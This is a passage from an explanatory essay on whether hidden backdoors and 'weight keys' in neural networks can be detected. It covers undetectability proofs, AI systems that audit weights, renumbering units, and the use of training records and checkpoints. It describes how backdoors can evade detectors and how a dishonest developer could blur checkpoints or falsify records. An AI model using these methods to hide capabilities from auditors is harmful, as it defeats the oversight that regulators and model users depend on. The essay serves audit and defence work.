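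Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no practical detector could find. They call a backdoor *black-box undetectable* if someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find an input on which it differs from an honestly trained model. A backdoor is *white-box undetectable* if even someone with all the weights cannot feasibly tell the two models apart.

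The white-box definition depends on a detector's advantage:

advantage = | P(it flags a backdoored model) − P(it flags an honest model) |

The detector in the earlier illustration has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. A detector that flags models at random has an advantage of zero. White-box undetectability means that every efficient detector has an advantage close to zero. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

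The proof covers two simple learning methods for networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, including problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that also underlie modern cryptography. Two later papers extend the idea to deeper networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers pretrained image classifiers of kinds used in practice. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee for a more restricted class of networks.

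| Proof | Models covered | Detectors ruled out | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Networks with one hidden layer | Efficient ones | Lattice or hidden-pattern problems are hard |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers | Efficient ones | Finding a faint pattern in a few of many coordinates is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on the later ones | All, even with unlimited computing | None |

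Choudhary and colleagues prove only that a detector can't tell the backdoored classifier from copies of the original with random noise added. An inspector who has the original, or who refuses any model with unexplained noise in its weights, could reject both. The backdoor also reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a careful buyer might notice.

The third proof allows a detector a small advantage over guessing, which shrinks as the model's first layer compresses its input more. If that layer turns 10,000 numbers into 100, the advantage is at most roughly the square root of 100/10,000, or 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A detector given one of two equally likely kinds of model would then identify which kind it was at most about 55 percent of the time.

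None of these results covers the language models in use today. Bogdanov and colleagues mention an earlier proof that does extend to language models, but it relies on a cryptographic tool that is far from practical and requires even the honest models to contain scrambled circuits. The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't overturn the assumptions in the table, because it is still far too slow to count as efficient.

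All these proofs are about backdoors that an input triggers, so they don't cover weight keys. The definition is easy to adapt, though. A key would be white-box undetectable if no efficient detector could tell a model with a key from one without. The tiered models would probably fail this definition, since their small units are already some evidence of a key.

By Shannon's condition, a short key that unlocks a large ability can stay hidden only from inspectors with limited computing power, so the strongest guarantee cannot apply to it. Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this problem because their backdoor exploits a weakness that honestly trained models also have, but whose location the trainer knows.

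Khilar's success does not conflict with these proofs, because the attackers in the proofs construct weights directly, whereas Khilar's attackers had to train the backdoor in with poisoned examples. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that training can install only triggers that are possible to learn, and that an inspector can therefore reconstruct them. Tiered models are also trained, but the program supplies the key, and the model learns only what the key unlocks. Kaneko's argument therefore does not show that an auditor could reconstruct a key.

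### AI systems that read weights

Auditors may soon be able to use AI systems for some of this work. In 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks and asked it what the networks did. Kundu repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), using more attempts, grading rules written in advance, and untrained networks as controls. In the tests below, Claude could not run the networks.

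| Question about the weights | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Is this network untrained? (asked of untrained networks) | 10 of 10 |
| Which Atari game does it play? | 14 of 20 |
| Which simple control task does it perform? | 13 of 40 |
| Which shape does this image generator draw? | 9 of 15 |
| In what language was its training text? | 5 of 15 |
| Which attention head copies repeated patterns? | 15 of 15 |
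| Which of these two models agrees with whatever the user suggests? | 6 of 6 |

Claude did best when it could recognize a known structure or work one out. When asked about training data, it often gave the answer that was most likely in general. It answered "English" for every text model, including those trained on Python code and on romanized Japanese. For the Python model, it found a useful clue, an unusually large effective vocabulary, but explained it away.

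The last test in the table is the closest to an audit. The models had about 100 million trainable weights, and Claude could analyze them with its own code. GPT-6 Astra had failed all four attempts, though it may not have had the vocabulary and embedding weights that Kundu supplied. Claude's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because there were only three pairs of models, with two attempts on each, and guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight.

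Claude's explanations were less reliable than its verdicts. In every run, the attention head it identified as responsible failed a check that Kundu had set in advance. Claude may still have been right, because the check measured where the head attends, while Claude's claim was about what the head outputs. When Claude could also observe the models' attention patterns on texts it wrote, all six of its explanations passed.

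A weight key is harder to find because it is a random list with no familiar structure to recognize. Large models also have too many weights for an AI auditor to read directly. Kundu's most compact format took about 2.6 tokens per weight, so writing out Inkling's weights would take about 2.5 trillion tokens. The auditor would have to write programs that analyze the weights, as Claude did for the larger models. The obvious first trial is to give the auditor TLM-70M and its ordinary twin and ask which has a key. Cost is no reason to delay, since the ten experiments in Kundu's study cost about $83 in total.

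### Renumbering the units

Even if nobody can find a key, a distributor might be able to break it by shuffling the units and heads within each layer. Gilkarov and Dubin used this method to scramble hidden malware. They tested it on image classifiers and a language model, using malware protected by error-correcting codes. Full shuffling made the malware unrecoverable in every case they report. Adding random noise to the weights did so only at a level that ruined the image classifiers' accuracy.

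Nobody seems to have tried such a shuffle on a tiered model's key. Randomly reordering a layer of 4,096 units leaves, on average, one unit in its old place, so the key would swap the wrong units almost everywhere. The recall results for partial keys suggest that even a modest share of wrong swaps is enough to hide the ability.

A key holder who kept the original file can still use her own copy, and she can also help people who have only the renumbered one. Renumbering moves each unit's weights without changing them, so she can match the units in the two files and write a new key as short as the old one. The same kind of alignment works against the secret rotation that Choi proposes.

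A distributor could give every downloader a different order, so that no single new key worked for everyone. But users could then no longer compare digital fingerprints to check that their file was the same as the one the evaluators tested. Someone could also circulate the original file along with the key. Renumbering also doesn't help an auditor determine whether a key exists.

### What a training record could show

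The training record is more promising, because someone reading the code could spot the extra passes with the weights rearranged, provided that code is what actually ran.

Data records could show which abilities a key unlocks. In addition to roughly 65 billion tokens of pretraining, the larger tiered model trained on 4 billion tokens to learn Spanish. A set of virology papers that large would be hard to overlook in an inventory. But a few dangerous procedures, like the 400 invented biographies, would fit in a small file that an inventory could miss.

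Saved copies of the weights, or checkpoints, could be even more revealing. Suppose an auditor has checkpoints from before and after a tiered model's private training, which changes only the weights that the key moves. Subtracting one from the other would show changes only in certain whole heads and units scattered across the layers, giving her an almost complete list of what the key moves. By comparison, an attacker working from the final weights of the biography model got 54 percent of the picks right. The auditor still wouldn't know how the units pair up, but she could ask the developer why those particular heads and units changed.

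The developer could blur this pattern by training all the weights a little more before saving the second checkpoint. Checkpoints from earlier in pretraining would still help, because the movable weights learn only from the keyed configuration. Of the versions that El Feghali and colleagues tested in detail, the one that uses the least compute trains the keyed configuration in one step out of twenty. In the other nineteen steps, tiered training does not adjust the movable weights to improve the public model, whereas ordinary training would.

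Compute records alone are much weaker evidence. Training a model in both configurations at every step doubles the computation, which a regulator might notice. But doing so at only one step in twenty adds 5 percent, which could easily be mistaken for crashed jobs and restarts. Compute records are more useful for checking whether the other records are complete, since a large amount of unexplained computation suggests that those records omit some of the training.

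All this evidence comes from the party under suspicion. A dishonest developer can hand over edited code, leave out a dataset, or supply checkpoints from a different run. An auditor therefore needs a way to check that the record matches the released model.

### Checking that the record is true

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the developer prove mathematically that a stated training program, run on stated data, produced the weights. The auditor can check the proof with far less computation than the training took. But producing the proof takes considerably more work than training alone, and they give no indication that anyone could yet do this for a large language model.

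The proof also has to cover the random numbers that training uses, such as the starting values of the weights. In the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker runs the correct program on the correct data and tampers only with the randomness. They suggest that the auditor supply the random numbers, that the developer prove it drew them properly, or that several servers generate them together, in which case only one of them has to be honest.

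Even a perfect proof would show only that the stated program ran. If the program contains a keyed training step, the proof confirms that the step ran, but someone still has to read the code and recognize what the step does. Goldwasser and colleagues note that verification works best when a customer specifies a standard training method and pays only for the computing. Verification is much harder when the provider also contributes expertise, as an AI developer does when it designs its own training.

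An auditor could instead rerun randomly chosen stretches of training, which would take less compute. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint, allowing for small rounding differences. If the real run was tiered and the declared code is ordinary, the movable weights should differ.

An audit of the training record works only if the developer cannot choose the checkpoints afterwards. During training, the developer could deposit a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint with a third party, which would reveal later changes without disclosing the weights. To cheat, the developer would then need a false sequence of checkpoints that leads to the real model and passes spot checks. Testers would need to try producing such a sequence to find out how hard it is.

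A company that downloads a model usually can't do any of this. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organizations get their models from others and can't see the training data or process. They recommend checking a model's provenance as one of several defenses. For such a company, this means relying on an auditor who had access to the training data and process.

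### Declared keys and evaluators inside laboratories

A developer that uses keys for legitimate access control can declare them and test every configuration. With one key, this doubles the number of models to evaluate. Several keys may allow more combinations than the developer intended. The three-key model of El Feghali and colleagues has four intended configurations: the public model with no keys applied, and the model with the first key, the first two, or all three. But each key moves different weights, so a person who obtained only the third could apply it alone. Three keys allow eight combinations, and testing the four unintended ones would be a sensible precaution.

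The scores of the keyed configurations should count in the decision to publish, because any key might leak. A developer that relies on the public configuration's low score is also relying on every key holder to keep their key secret for as long as the model is dangerous.

A signed declaration that no other key exists makes concealment riskier, because it is a specific claim that an employee could contradict and a court could punish if it were false. It does not expose undeclared keys.

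Outsiders might also be present during training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei outlines legislation for leading laboratories that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and on-site evaluators. An evaluator with enough access could read the code before it runs, choose which checkpoints to keep, and ask engineers why a run needed a second pass through the model. This would address the main weakness of a training record, which is that the developer decides afterwards what to show.

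How much an inside evaluator finds would depend on her access and independence. A laboratory might run thousands of experiments, and an evaluator who sees only those on a prepared list is not much better off than an outside auditor. Insiders who plant a key without the company's knowledge would also try to hide it from her, but an honest developer would help her look for it.

The proposal is also limited to leading laboratories. No one yet knows whether people who modify and redistribute a public model can add a working key to it. If they can, an evaluator's report on the original would not cover the altered copies, and a company that downloads one would need a training record from everyone who had changed it.
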